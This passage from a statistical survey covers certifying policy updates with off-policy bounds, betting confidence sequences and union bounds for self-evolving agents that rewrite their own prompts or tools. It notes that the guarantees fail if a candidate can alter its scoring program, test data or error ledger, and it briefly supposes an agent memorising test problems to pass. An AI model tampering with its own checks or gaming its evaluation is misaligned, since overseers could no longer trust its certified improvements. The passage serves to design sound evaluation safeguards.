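They also simulated what they call gated deployment, in which the candidate replaces the baseline as soon as the lower bound on its reward advantage rises above zero. The task was to classify handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The baseline gave every digit a probability of at least 1%, which kept the weights at or below 100. The candidate's true advantage was about 0.17. With α = 0.01, the off-policy bound crossed zero after 657 samples. An ordinary A/B test with a confidence sequence needed 440 samples and used the candidate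 for 220 of them.

The off-policy method therefore took about 50% more samples, but no user received the candidate's answers before it passed. The A/B test would have given some users the candidate's answers even if the candidate had been worse. Both figures come from bounds averaged over five runs, so they do not show how much the waiting time varies. The advantage of 0.17 is also large, and a smaller one would take much longer to certify with either method.

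### Adding a reward prediction

The tester can reduce the variation further by predicting each reward from the context and action. Let r̂(a) be the predicted reward for action a, made before the visit. The tester replaces the weighted reward wr with

φ = w(r − r̂(action taken)) + average of r̂(a) over the candidate's actions.

The prediction does not change the expected value of φ, because the tester subtracts a weighted prediction and adds an average with the same expected value. A bad prediction therefore does not invalidate the guarantee, while a good one means that the large weights multiply only small prediction errors. Statisticians call such estimates doubly robust.

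φ can be negative. Suppose the tester in the example correctly predicts 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the average over the candidate's actions is 0.70. A visitor who sees B and does not click gives φ = 4 × (0 − 0.75) + 0.70 = −2.30. With a weight of 1,000, φ could be close to −1,000, and the gambler would have to make tiny bets to avoid bankruptcy.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues solve this by truncating the prediction instead of the reward or the weight. They choose a number k and replace r̂(a) with k/w(a) wherever that is smaller, where w(a) is the weight of action a. The weighted prediction then never exceeds k, so φ is never below −k. A bet against v therefore cannot make the gambler's wealth negative as long as λ is less than 1/(v + k), however large the weights are. If the tester truncates the prediction in both parts of the formula, φ still has the right expected value, so the game against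 the true value is fair. Ville's inequality requires only a fair game and wealth that cannot become negative.

| k | Lowest φ in the example | Standard deviation of φ | Largest permitted bet against 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prediction) | 0 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| 1 | −0.70 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 3 (prediction never truncated) | −2.30 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

A larger k makes more use of the prediction but forces the gambler to bet less. In simulations with easily predictable rewards, Waudby-Smith and colleagues found that a larger k made the interval wider at first and narrower later. They suggest setting k to the median of past weights, or to half of a rough guess at the maximum. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that using a prediction in the digit task greatly improved their lower bound but made the upper bound somewhat worse. When they split the initial wealth between a game with the prediction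 and one without it, they got the better bound on both sides.

Clipping the weights themselves is a cruder alternative. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) caps each trajectory's weight, scales the results to lie between 0 and 1, and applies a betting confidence sequence. Clipping lowers the expected value of a nonnegative quantity, so a lower bound on reward remains valid but may never approach the true value. For the same reason, an estimate of harm computed with clipped weights is too low unless the tester corrects for the clipping.

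### When the baseline keeps learning

The baseline may change while the log grows, for example because it is a learning algorithm. The tester then calculates each weight from the probabilities the baseline used on that visit. Those probabilities may depend on everything that happened earlier, since each bet only has to be fair given the past. Thompson sampling, a learning method that chooses actions at random in proportion to their chance of being best, can produce a usable log if the tester can calculate its action probabilities. Algorithms that always take the action with the highest estimated value plus an uncertainty margin can't, because they give every other action a probability of zero.

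If the baseline improves, the candidate has to beat a moving target. Bounding the two policies' rewards separately would require a union bound with α/2 for each. Waudby-Smith and colleagues avoid this by betting on the difference directly. For each visit they calculate

θ = w₁r − (1 − w₂(1 − r)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two policies. The expected value of θ is the difference between their rewards, and θ is never below −1, so a single game can use the whole allowance. If the second policy is the one collecting the data, w₂ is 1 and θ equals w₁r − r, as in the gated deployment experiment.

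As with unweighted rewards, the simplest betting bound requires the candidate policy's expected reward to stay constant. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated a policy whose value changed abruptly after 1,000 visits, and the bound then failed to cover the average value so far. Their alternatives based on empirical-Bernstein mixtures and stitching do cover this average, and the mixture was again tighter in practice.

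### Choosing among a fixed set of policies

A tester can evaluate many policies from one log, since only the weights differ. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses this to find the best of m policies listed in advance. Each policy gets its own confidence sequence with an error allowance of α/m. The tester eliminates a policy when its upper bound falls below the highest lower bound among the others, and can stop when only one policy remains.

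By the union bound, all m sequences hold at all times with probability at least 1 − α. When they do, the best policy is never eliminated, because its upper bound is at least its true value and no other policy's lower bound exceeds that value. So if the tester stops with one policy left, that policy is the best on the list with probability at least 1 − α. Every policy on the list could still be unsafe, so the tester can also compare the remaining policy's lower bound with a safety requirement. This comparison needs no further correction, because the lower bound is also valid when the tester stops.

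A union bound over policies is still needed because each policy has its own unknown value, and nobody knows in advance how far their errors overlap. This makes the intervals moderately wider. In the stitched bound that Molitor uses, with an accumulated variance of 10,000, the main term is about 12% wider for ten policies than for one, and about a third wider for 1,000. A tester who can tolerate some false passes could instead limit the expected proportion of errors among the accepted policies. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that tests built from e-processes can do this however the policies' results depend on one another.

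Molitor simulated ten policies and compared the sequential method's stopping time with a fixed sample size planned to find the best policy 90% of the time. When the gap between the best and second-best policies was 25% larger than planned, the sequential method saved about 20% of the sample on average. When the gap was two to three times as large, it saved 60% to 80%. It saved samples because the plan had assumed too small a gap. The required sample is roughly proportional to 1/gap², so a fixed design planned for the doubled gap would have saved 75%, somewhat more than the sequential method did, but the planner would have had to know the gap in advance.

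Molitor also reanalysed an experiment that tested ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight policies gave every user the same treatment. The method eliminated video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users, two more treatments after 4,000 and 11,000, and the control condition after 13,000. Three treatments remained at the end, including the two that the original study had identified as most effective. The method therefore did not identify a single best treatment, but it did show that at least one was better than doing nothing.

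### How much the choice of bound matters

None of the experiments by Karampatziakis, Waudby-Smith, Molitor and their colleagues replaces a per-look union bound with a confidence sequence and keeps everything else the same. Karampatziakis and colleagues compare their intervals with one that is valid only at a single look, and Molitor and colleagues compare against a fixed sample size. So these papers do not measure how much certified reward or time changing the bound alone would save.

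For Hoeffding-type bounds, the earlier calculations give the answer, because the maximum weight multiplies every deduction by the same factor. Suppose the estimate in the offer example stays at 0.70 and the tester looks after every visit, with a two-sided α of 0.05. After 10,000 visits, the normal mixture with ρ = 1,000 deducts 0.061 and certifies a value of at least 0.639. The union bound, with a share of α/(t(t+1)) for look t, deducts 0.133 and certifies 0.567. The mixture needs about 3,800 visits to certify 0.60, and the union bound needs about 18,700.

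When the largest weight is rare, switching from a range-based bound to one that adapts to the variance can matter even more than replacing the union bound with a mixture. In the trial with weights of 5 and 1,000, using a mixture would still leave a deduction far too large to be useful.

### When the guarantee fails

Every method in this section relies on the recorded action probabilities. Suppose a software fault makes the baseline show offer B to 25% of visitors, while the log still records a probability of 20%. The estimated reward for the candidate then approaches 0.84 instead of 0.70, and more data only makes the false result look more certain. The average weight also approaches 1.19 instead of 1. A tester can monitor for this with a separate betting game against an average of 1, which here would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 400 visits. An average near 1 does not prove that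 the probabilities are right, since errors in different contexts can cancel.

Coverage fails if the candidate takes actions that the baseline never takes. If the candidate would show a third offer to 30% of visitors and the baseline never shows it, the average weight approaches 0.7. The simple weighted average treats the missing offer as earning nothing, so a lower bound on reward is too low but still valid. With a bet on the weights, or a reward prediction without truncation, the lower bound can be too high. Having the baseline occasionally try every action, as in the digit experiment, prevents this problem. For two bank advertising campaigns, Theocharous and colleagues based their evaluation on data from a random strategy, which handled roughly 10% of visits in one campaign and 6% in the other.

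A different problem arises when an action affects what happens later. Someone who sees an annoying advertisement may not come back, so the baseline's log contains different later visits from those the candidate would have produced. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow contexts to depend on earlier contexts but not on earlier actions. If that condition fails, their bound still holds, but only for how the candidate would do at each visit after the baseline had made all the earlier choices. To evaluate the candidate's long-term effect, Theocharous and colleagues count each user's whole series of visits, or episode, as a single observation. Counting the visits as independent trials would overstate the evidence.

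An episode's weight is the product of its actions' weights, so it can grow exponentially with the episode's length. The table illustrates this for the original candidate, which shows B with probability 0.8, and for a more cautious one, which shows B with probability 0.3. Both choose independently at each visit.

| Visits per episode | Largest weight, original | Standard deviation, original | Largest weight, cautious | Standard deviation, cautious |
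|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 19 | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 363 | 58 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 131,000 | 3,300 | 1.5 |

With ten visits per episode, the baseline most often shows A eight times and B twice, which gives the episode a weight of 0.0002. The candidate would most often show A twice and B eight times. An episode like that has a weight of 4,096 but occurs only about once in 13,600 episodes of the baseline's log. Most logs of a few thousand episodes therefore contain almost no information about the original candidate, and their average weight is usually far below 1. Adapting to the variance doesn't help much because the variance is very large.

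Theocharous and colleagues reduce the problem by weighting each reward only by the actions up to that point, so later visits in an episode do not affect the weight on the first click. They also mix random choices into the candidate policy, which brings it closer to the random strategy that collected the data. This tightens the bound, but the bound then applies to the mixed policy, which may be worse than the original.

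The exact bound was still very loose. In a simulation with a heavy-tailed distribution similar to that of weighted returns, the nominal 95% lower bound never exceeded the true mean in 100,000 trials at each sample size, although a 95% bound may do so in 5% of trials. Two approximate methods, the t-test and the bootstrap, gave tighter bounds with error rates near or below 5%. Their assumptions are not strictly true, so their error rates can exceed 5% in other cases. Both are also designed for a single look at the data.

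## Testing a new candidate policy in every round

A tester can use a log to certify one policy, but a system that keeps learning keeps producing new ones. Each candidate that passes becomes the baseline for the next round, so the tester has a new pair of policies to compare. In this section, δ is the error allowance for the whole run, and αₖ is the share of it for the candidate in round k. An error means accepting a candidate that is no better than the baseline it replaces, even if the change is harmless.

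### Why a confidence sequence for each candidate is not enough

In the betting version of a confidence sequence, the tester starts a new game for each candidate with one unit of money. If the candidate is useless, its game reaches 20 units with probability at most 5%, however long the tester plays. This limit applies to each game separately, so every new game adds another chance of a false pass.

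The tester cannot carry wealth from one candidate's game into the next, although they can carry it between successive trials of a single candidate. The combined wealth would measure the evidence that at least one candidate so far was an improvement, without showing which one. If the first candidate is a real improvement and its game ends at 20 units, a useless second candidate would start with 20 units and pass immediately.

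The tester therefore has to divide the starting money among the games. If game k starts with αₖ/δ of a unit and the αₖ add up to δ, the games start with one unit in total. The total money in the games against useless candidates then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Game k reaches 1/δ by itself when its money has grown by a factor of 1/αₖ, which is the union bound's threshold.

With δ = 0.05 and a share of δ/(k(k+1)) for round k, the money in the tenth game must multiply by 2,200. The natural logarithm of 2,200 is 7.7, of which 3.0 comes from δ and 4.7 from dividing δ among rounds. Also dividing the tenth share among 1,000 looks would add another 6.9. Betting makes the 6.9 unnecessary, so the tester can look after every trial and stop early if the candidate is clearly better, but it doesn't remove the 4.7.

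### A guarantee for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines a betting test within each round with a union bound across rounds. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM) replace the proof with a statistical test.

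In each round, the system proposes changes and can screen them on development data. The tester then freezes one candidate, the baseline, the scoring rule and the test, and records the share αₖ before seeing any confirmation data. Both versions attempt the same randomly drawn tasks. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the candidate's score minus the baseline's lies between −1 and 1 on each task, and the tester bets that the average difference is positive. The candidate replaces the baseline if the wealth reaches 1/αₖ. The test uses up its share even if the candidate fails or the test is interrupted.

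The theorem says that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than its baseline is at most δ, even if the run never ends. To prove it, let Hₖ be the event that candidate k is no better, and let Aₖ be the event that it passes. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, a useless candidate passes with probability at most αₖ. Averaging over all possible histories gives

P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ E[αₖ].

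Adding up the rounds gives

P(at least one false pass) ≤ E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ δ.

The tenth candidate usually depends on the results of the first nine rounds. This does not affect the proof, because the tester fixes the candidate and its share before drawing the new data.

If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks never change, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises the expected score, so the expected score never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that any candidate will pass, and a tester who rejects every candidate satisfies it. It also applies only to average scores, so an accepted candidate could still have a rare but catastrophic failure.

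SGM covers a system that rewrites itself only if candidates cannot alter the scoring program, the choice of test data or the record of spent shares. Changing any of these requires a separate argument that the new test is valid.

### What later rounds cost

Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. If the candidate's true gain is μ and the tester accepts a probability β of missing it, the number of paired trials has to exceed

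(2/μ²) × ( √ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β) )².

The table applies this to a gain of 0.05 and 80% power (β = 0.2). The last column shows roughly how many pairs a betting test needs if the candidate alone succeeds on 10% of tasks and the baseline alone on 5%. This estimate assumes the test uses the best constant bet from the start.

| Test | Error share | Pairs, Hoeffding | Pairs, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any round, if each candidate gets 0.05 | 0.05 | 7,200 | 350 |
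| Round 1 of a run with δ = 0.05 | 0.025 | 8,100 | 430 |
| Round 10 | 0.00045 | 13,100 | 910 |
| Round 100 | 0.000005 | 18,200 | 1,440 |
| Each of 100 planned rounds, equal shares | 0.0005 | 13,000 | 890 |

The number of pairs needed per round rises slowly. With Hoeffding's bound, even the millionth round would need only about 37,000 pairs, five times as many as a test without any division. The first 100 rounds need about 1.6 million pairs in total, compared with 720,000 if each candidate gets 0.05. Equal shares reduce the total to 1.3 million, but only if the tester knows in advance that there will be 100 rounds. They require more pairs than the decreasing shares in each of the first nine rounds and fewer in each round from the tenth on.

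The number of pairs needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the round number. Halving the gain from 0.05 to 0.025 quadruples the number of pairs, almost as large an increase as going from the first round to the millionth. The betting column shows how much adapting to the variance also helps. The variance is low here because most paired trials end in a tie.

### How much protection the division bought

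In one set of experiments by Wu and colleagues, a program chose how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals numerically. Its score was the proportion of 36 integrals it got right to within a tolerance. Each run had 40 rounds, and in each round the program tested a move up or down a list of seven settings. It first screened the move on eight randomly drawn tasks, and some versions then ran a betting test on up to 1,024 more. The table gives results from 2,000 runs at the looser of two tolerances.

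| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a false pass | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Betting test, 5% for each candidate | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Betting test, 5% for the whole run | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |

SGM used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Nearly all of that increase came from adding a proper test, since dividing the allowance among rounds required only 8% more evaluations than testing each candidate at 5%. Dividing the allowance had no visible benefit here, because the betting test made no errors either way. No errors in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.2%. At the tighter tolerance, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other methods with fewer evaluations.

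A second set of experiments is more informative because both betting versions made mistakes. Each candidate had a strong gain, a weak gain of 0.05, no effect or a loss of 0.10, and every trial returned +1 or −1. Wu and colleagues ran four settings that differed in the size of the strong gain and in whether past success made strong candidates more likely. Across these settings, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false pass when each candidate was tested at 5%, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under SGM. The next table gives the two settings in which past success did not affect the chance of a strong candidate.

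| Strong gain | Allowance of 5% for | Runs with a false pass | Improvements accepted per run | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | each candidate | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 |
| 0.25 | the whole run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 |
| 0.10 | each candidate | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | the whole run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

SGM lost about 4% of the final utility with the larger gain and three quarters with the smaller one. It prevented very little harm, because almost all the false passes under the weaker rule were candidates with no effect. A harmful candidate passed in at most one run out of 2,000.

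Harmful candidates did so badly because of how the test bet. It always bet 0.2, so a win multiplied the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. A candidate with a true loss of 0.10 wins 45% of the time, and 0.45 × 1.2² + 0.55 × 0.8² equals exactly 1, so the square of its wealth is a fair game. By Ville's inequality, its wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 1/400, compared with a limit of 1/20 for a candidate with no effect. A per-candidate test at 5% is therefore much stricter than its nominal level for clearly harmful changes, but the limit for a candidate only slightly worse than the baseline is still nearly 5%.

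Wu and colleagues also calculated how quickly the chance of accepting a gain of 0.10 falls over the rounds, with at most 512 trials per candidate. The last column gives the highest power any test could have under the same limits.

| Error share | Power of the test used | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for each candidate | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Round 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Round 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
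| Round 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Round 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the problem is that a bet of 0.2 is too large for a gain of 0.10. It loses money very slowly on average, so a candidate passes only through an early run of luck. But the last column shows that a better bet would not have been enough in the tenth round. With the ideal bet of 0.1, the wealth typically needs about 600 trials to reach 20 and about 1,540 to reach 2,200, so 512 trials are too few in both cases. The steep loss of utility in the simulation comes from holding the number of trials fixed while the required evidence grows.

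### Certified changes in a real learning system

The experiments with real learning systems provide much weaker evidence. The first version of the SGM paper, from October 2025, presented several case studies as examples of the method, but the revision of September 2026 no longer counts them as certified improvements. In one, an image classifier gained 2.2 percentage points on average over 30 paired training runs, but the lower bounds shown were negative. With Hoeffding's bound and an error share of 0.05, certifying a gain of that size would take about 12,000 pairs. In a game where a program lands a spacecraft, the lower bounds stayed below zero for all 19 paired runs. In a third case, a 40-round run of an image classifier adopted a change at round 21. Wu and colleagues recalculated a bound for it under several plausible assumptions, and it was negative each time. The changes may still have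 been real improvements, but the evidence was too weak to certify them.

The revision replaces these cases with a short new run. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on images from 100 categories, then continued the training at several learning rates and selected the most promising version. In 25,000 random draws from a confirmation pool, only this candidate was right 3,941 times and only the old version was right 954 times. The candidate's accuracy was therefore 11.9 percentage points higher, and it became the new baseline. They then repeated the process from this baseline. The second candidate scored 0.4 points higher on the development data, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the confirmation test, so they kept the baseline.

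The run shows that the procedure can accept a large improvement, continue from it and then decline a doubtful one. Two rounds are too few to estimate error rates. Both tests used a sample size fixed in advance, so the run did not test early stopping. The second candidate would also have failed at the ordinary 5% level.

### The case for controlling each candidate separately

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues against dividing the allowance among rounds. It is about self-evolving agents, programs built around a language model that rewrite their own instructions or tools. Most of them keep a change if it raises the score on a small development set. Because the score fluctuates, an agent that applies this rule many times will keep many changes that do nothing.

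PACE runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. If the new version is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining problem. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the new version each time, so its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. It accepts the new version when its wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses or ten wins with one loss. The chance of accepting a version that is no better is at most 5% for each candidate separately.

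ZayxShawn tried this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems. In each round, a separate language model suggested one edit to the prompt, while the models being tested stayed the same. The development set had 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 was used to check each decision afterwards. In the first experiment, the prompt contained one damaging instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. The table gives averages over five runs.

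| Model size | Rule | Changes kept per run | Judged false afterwards | Gain in accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Keep if the score rises | 3.4 | 42% | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0.57 ± 0.04 |
| 3 billion | Keep if the score rises | 3.0 | 30% | 0.54 ± 0.30 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0.74 ± 0.04 |

PACE kept only the real improvement. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule because it could stop early. A paired test with a fixed sample size matched PACE on accuracy and false passes, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from using a test at all. ZayxShawn says that the fixed-sample test becomes less reliable when the error level or the size of the development set changes, but the published comparison of those settings includes figures only for PACE and the usual rule.

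In the second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. The usual rule kept between 13 and 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted one change across three runs with each of the two smaller models, and none in three runs with the largest model or in nine further runs on other tasks. The 33% false rate reported for the smaller models must be an average over their runs, which means that both accepted changes were false. A false change therefore passed in 2 of the 18 runs. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with a guarantee that covers each candidate and not the whole run.

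ZayxShawn's main argument against a correction across rounds is that it would miss real improvements. The evidence is a comparison with a method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of accepted changes that are false. This method missed the planted improvement completely at an error level of 0.01. It gained 0.41 instead of about 0.57 with a development set of only 20 problems.

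The comparison did not include a union bound over rounds, but its effect is easy to estimate. At SGM's threshold for round ten, the PACE test would need 19 wins in a row instead of eight. The planted improvement of 57 points gives about 23 wins on 40 problems, enough to pass up to round 23 if there are no losses. So a test with a guarantee for the whole run would probably still have accepted this improvement. An improvement of 18 points gives about seven wins, too few to pass reliably even at the ordinary 5% level. ZayxShawn tested a milder planted error of about that size, and PACE captured on average 0.14 of a possible 0.18. With 19 wins required, it would have captured almost none.

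ZayxShawn also objects that a fixed correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance. This is true if every test gets an equal share of δ, but not if the shares decrease, as with δ/(k(k+1)).

Wu and colleagues want a guarantee for the whole run because an accepted change affects everything after it. The system generates its next candidates from the new version, and a developer who later restores the old one still loses the time and computing spent building on the new one. But their own simulations support ZayxShawn's position for short runs in which a typical mistake does no harm. The position is weaker for long runs. After 1,000 useless candidates, a test at 5% per candidate can have let through as many as 50, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much damage the worst of them does. PACE's rule therefore suits developers who can easily undo changes, but not those for whom one bad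 update could cause serious harm.

### Reusing the test data

PACE uses the same 40 problems in every round. Its proof assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning on each problem, given the results so far. Reusing the problems can break this assumption if the agent has adapted to them. ZayxShawn treats this as a question for experiments and makes no theoretical claim.

Wu and colleagues partly solve this problem by drawing a new sample for each confirmation test. After freezing the candidate classifier, they drew 25,000 images at random with replacement from the same pool of 49,968, and many images appeared in both rounds. Freezing the candidate fixes its result on every image in the pool, even if nobody has calculated it, so the new draws are a random sample of those results. The test is therefore valid however many times earlier rounds used the same images, but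 it would not be valid if it reused the earlier draws.

However, the guarantee then covers only the average score on the pool. An agent that memorised the answers to 40 development problems would score perfectly and correctly pass a test of that score without being any better at mathematics. A large pool makes this kind of learning harder, and a separate audit can detect it. In the classifier run, the accepted candidate gained 11.9 points on the confirmation draws and 12.0 points on 12,804 images not used in any decision. There was no sign of adaptation to the pool, though there was little opportunity for it in two rounds.

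### When small losses add up

Some approval rules allow a candidate to be slightly worse than the baseline. Regulators of medical products often use these rules, called non-inferiority tests, because a new version may be cheaper or more convenient. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied what happens when a manufacturer repeatedly updates medical software under such a rule. According to Wu and colleagues, the study found that quality can decline gradually over a series of approvals, a problem known as bio-creep.

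Suppose the rule permits a loss of up to 0.02 per update and the original version has an accuracy of 0.80. If ten successive updates each lose 0.015, accuracy falls to 0.65. Every approval is correct under the rule, so reducing the error allowance would not help. The tester can prevent the decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version, or by requiring a strict improvement each time, as SGM does.

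Feng and colleagues had already proposed ways to limit the number of bad approvals over an unlimited period, including one that limits the probability of making even a single bad approval. They also noted that the power to approve good updates declines as the error allowance runs out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this work as a main forerunner of SGM and don't claim either idea as new.

One component of *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM and also allows small losses. It runs the edited and unedited agents on the same tasks and uses a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts an amount that depends on how far the edit has shifted the distribution of rewards, because an agent in use can change the situations it encounters. The edit passes if the result is no lower than a small negative number. With a tolerance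 of 0.01, thirty accepted edits could lower the expected reward by 0.30 even if the test made no errors, so SGM's promise that the score never falls does not carry over.

Sengupta's shares decrease more slowly than δ/(k(k+1)) and are larger from about round 54. The benefit is small. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.05, round 100 would need about 17,800 pairs instead of 18,200. Sengupta states that the whole combination has not been proved safe when the agent generates its own edits and data. The live software-engineering experiments did not use the gate because it took too long to run, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

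*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for accepting edits to a harness, which is everything around a fixed language model, such as its prompts, tools and control program. The rule allows losses on some tasks but not overall. It separates the tasks that the current agent fails from those it succeeds on. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks. If an edit adds 0.05 to the overall reward through the failed tasks and changes the reward on the others by at most 0.03 on average, the overall gain is at least 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.026. The tester also subtracts margins for sampling error and accepts the edit only if the remainder is positive.

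If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to no more than the allowance for the run, then with probability at least one minus that allowance, the final agent's expected reward exceeds the original's by at least the sum of the certified minimum gains. This follows from applying the union bound to the size of each gain as well as its sign. The guarantee holds only if the reward and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout the run.

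Cai and colleagues generated 288 edits for a data-science programming agent, and only two passed validation. When they later ran the candidates repeatedly on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. These figures are uncertain, and the target was loose enough that meeting it did not guarantee an overall gain. One rejected edit is clearer evidence of a missed opportunity. The target was a contribution of at least 0.05 from the failed tasks. Validation estimated the edit's contribution at 0.146, but with only 48 validation tasks, the lower bound was 0.038. Further runs on the audit tasks showed, with 95% confidence, a contribution of at least 0.055 and an overall gain of at least 0.056.

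### Testing several candidates in one round

Testing candidates in rounds requires a strict correction partly because each candidate arrives after the previous decision. If several candidates are ready at once and the tester evaluates them on the same data, their errors overlap, and a correction that accounts for the overlap can be less strict than a union bound.

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) does this for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Policies with nearby cutoffs treat most people identically, so their estimated rewards are correlated. Like the method by Thomas and colleagues, CSPI-MT uses one fifth of the data to select candidates and the rest to test them. Selecting a single cutoff from so little data is unreliable, so CSPI-MT can select several. It estimates the correlations between their results, simulates many sets of random errors with the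 same correlations, and chooses the threshold that contains all the candidates' errors in 95% of the simulations.

For ten candidates whose estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, this gives a threshold of about 2.08 standard errors. The threshold is 1.645 for a single candidate and 2.58 for ten under the union bound. To detect a given gain with 80% power, the tester would need 38% more data than for one candidate, compared with 89% more under the union bound. If the estimates were uncorrelated, the two corrections would give almost the same threshold.

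In two simulations with a 5% allowance, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as an approximate version of the older method. On data from 33,797 French jobseekers, it did so about 50% more often. But a version of the new method that tests only one cutoff improved on the older method by similar amounts, so much of the benefit came from a more precise estimator rather than from testing several candidates. The guarantee relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only in very large samples. It also covers only one set of candidates, selected before anyone looks at the test data. If a developer uses the results to design the next set, that set needs fresh data and its own share of the allowance.

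Deploying several policies at once can also make later tests easier. When all the logged data comes from one policy, off-policy evaluation gives precise estimates for candidates that resemble it, because their importance weights are small. Equally good candidates that behave differently get noisy estimates and usually fail, so the system tends to approve near-copies of the policy it already uses. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) describe this problem in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*. Their method deploys several different policies that have each passed a safety test and divides the next batch of data equally among them. They prove that, when the next candidates are unknown, equal division has the best worst case for making the estimates similarly precise.

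Cohen and colleagues require safety with probability 1 − δ at each iteration, not over the whole run, and use the approximate t-test to check it. A developer who always has many policies running might care more about the proportion of bad ones than about whether there are any. Limiting the false discovery rate suits that aim but gives a weaker guarantee. At a rate of 5%, about ten of 200 accepted changes could have been accepted wrongly.

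### Can certification continue forever?

Because the total allowance for error is finite, the shares given to later rounds must approach zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that tests each candidate on new evidence will eventually stop accepting changes, even if it keeps producing real improvements.

The proof compares each candidate with a useless one. Suppose that in every round, no set of results is more than C times as likely with the actual candidate as with a useless one. A test that passes the useless candidate with probability at most αₖ then passes the actual candidate with probability at most Cαₖ. Summed over all rounds, these bounds limit the expected number of accepted changes to at most Cδ. This is finite, so the probability of accepting infinitely many changes is zero.

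If each round has ten trials that return +1 or −1, C is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With δ = 0.05, the expected number of accepted changes over an endless run is then no more than 51. With 512 trials per round, the upper limit on C has 155 digits, so the theorem is no use for predicting when progress will stop. The earlier power figures are a better guide. With at most 512 trials and a gain of 0.10, no test could have more than a 4% chance of accepting the candidate in round 40.

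The limit holds only if the same C applies in every round, so a tester can avoid it by collecting more evidence in later rounds. For a fixed gain, the increase can be modest. In the example with a gain of 0.05, adding about 5,000 pairs for each tenfold increase in the round number is enough to keep the power at 80%.

But gains cannot stay the same size in every round if the reward has a maximum. An agent that already earns 0.99 out of 1 can improve by at most 0.01. To detect a gain of 0.005 in round ten, the Hoeffding test would need about 1.3 million pairs. A betting test needs far fewer because most pairs are ties at this reward level. If the candidate alone succeeds on 1% of tasks and the baseline alone on 0.5%, the betting test typically needs about 9,000 pairs. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of candidate runs must grow at least in proportion to 1/u, where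 u is the remaining distance to the maximum reward. The number required by Hoeffding's bound grows like 1/u², while the number required by the betting test in this example grows like 1/u.

Candidates can also share evidence, as they do to a limited extent when correlated tests use the same data set. If a tester can bound the errors of a single model and calculate every candidate's reward from it, each new candidate does not need its own share of the allowed error probability. The guarantee then depends on the model's assumptions instead of on a direct test.

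The remaining option is a weaker guarantee, such as a 5% error allowance for each candidate, a limit on the proportion of false passes, or a new allowance every year. Any of these can be used indefinitely, but none limits the risk of a false pass over the whole run.

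## Keeping a learning system within its constraints at every step

A system that learns while in use, such as a robot or a recommendation engine, often has no separate test phase. Before each step, it has to use the data it has so far to work out which actions are safe. If its bounds are wide, few actions qualify and the system keeps returning to the baseline. It then collects less reward, and it learns less because repeating the baseline reveals little about the alternatives. In this section, δ limits the probability that any bound the learner uses fails during the run.

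### Conservative bandits

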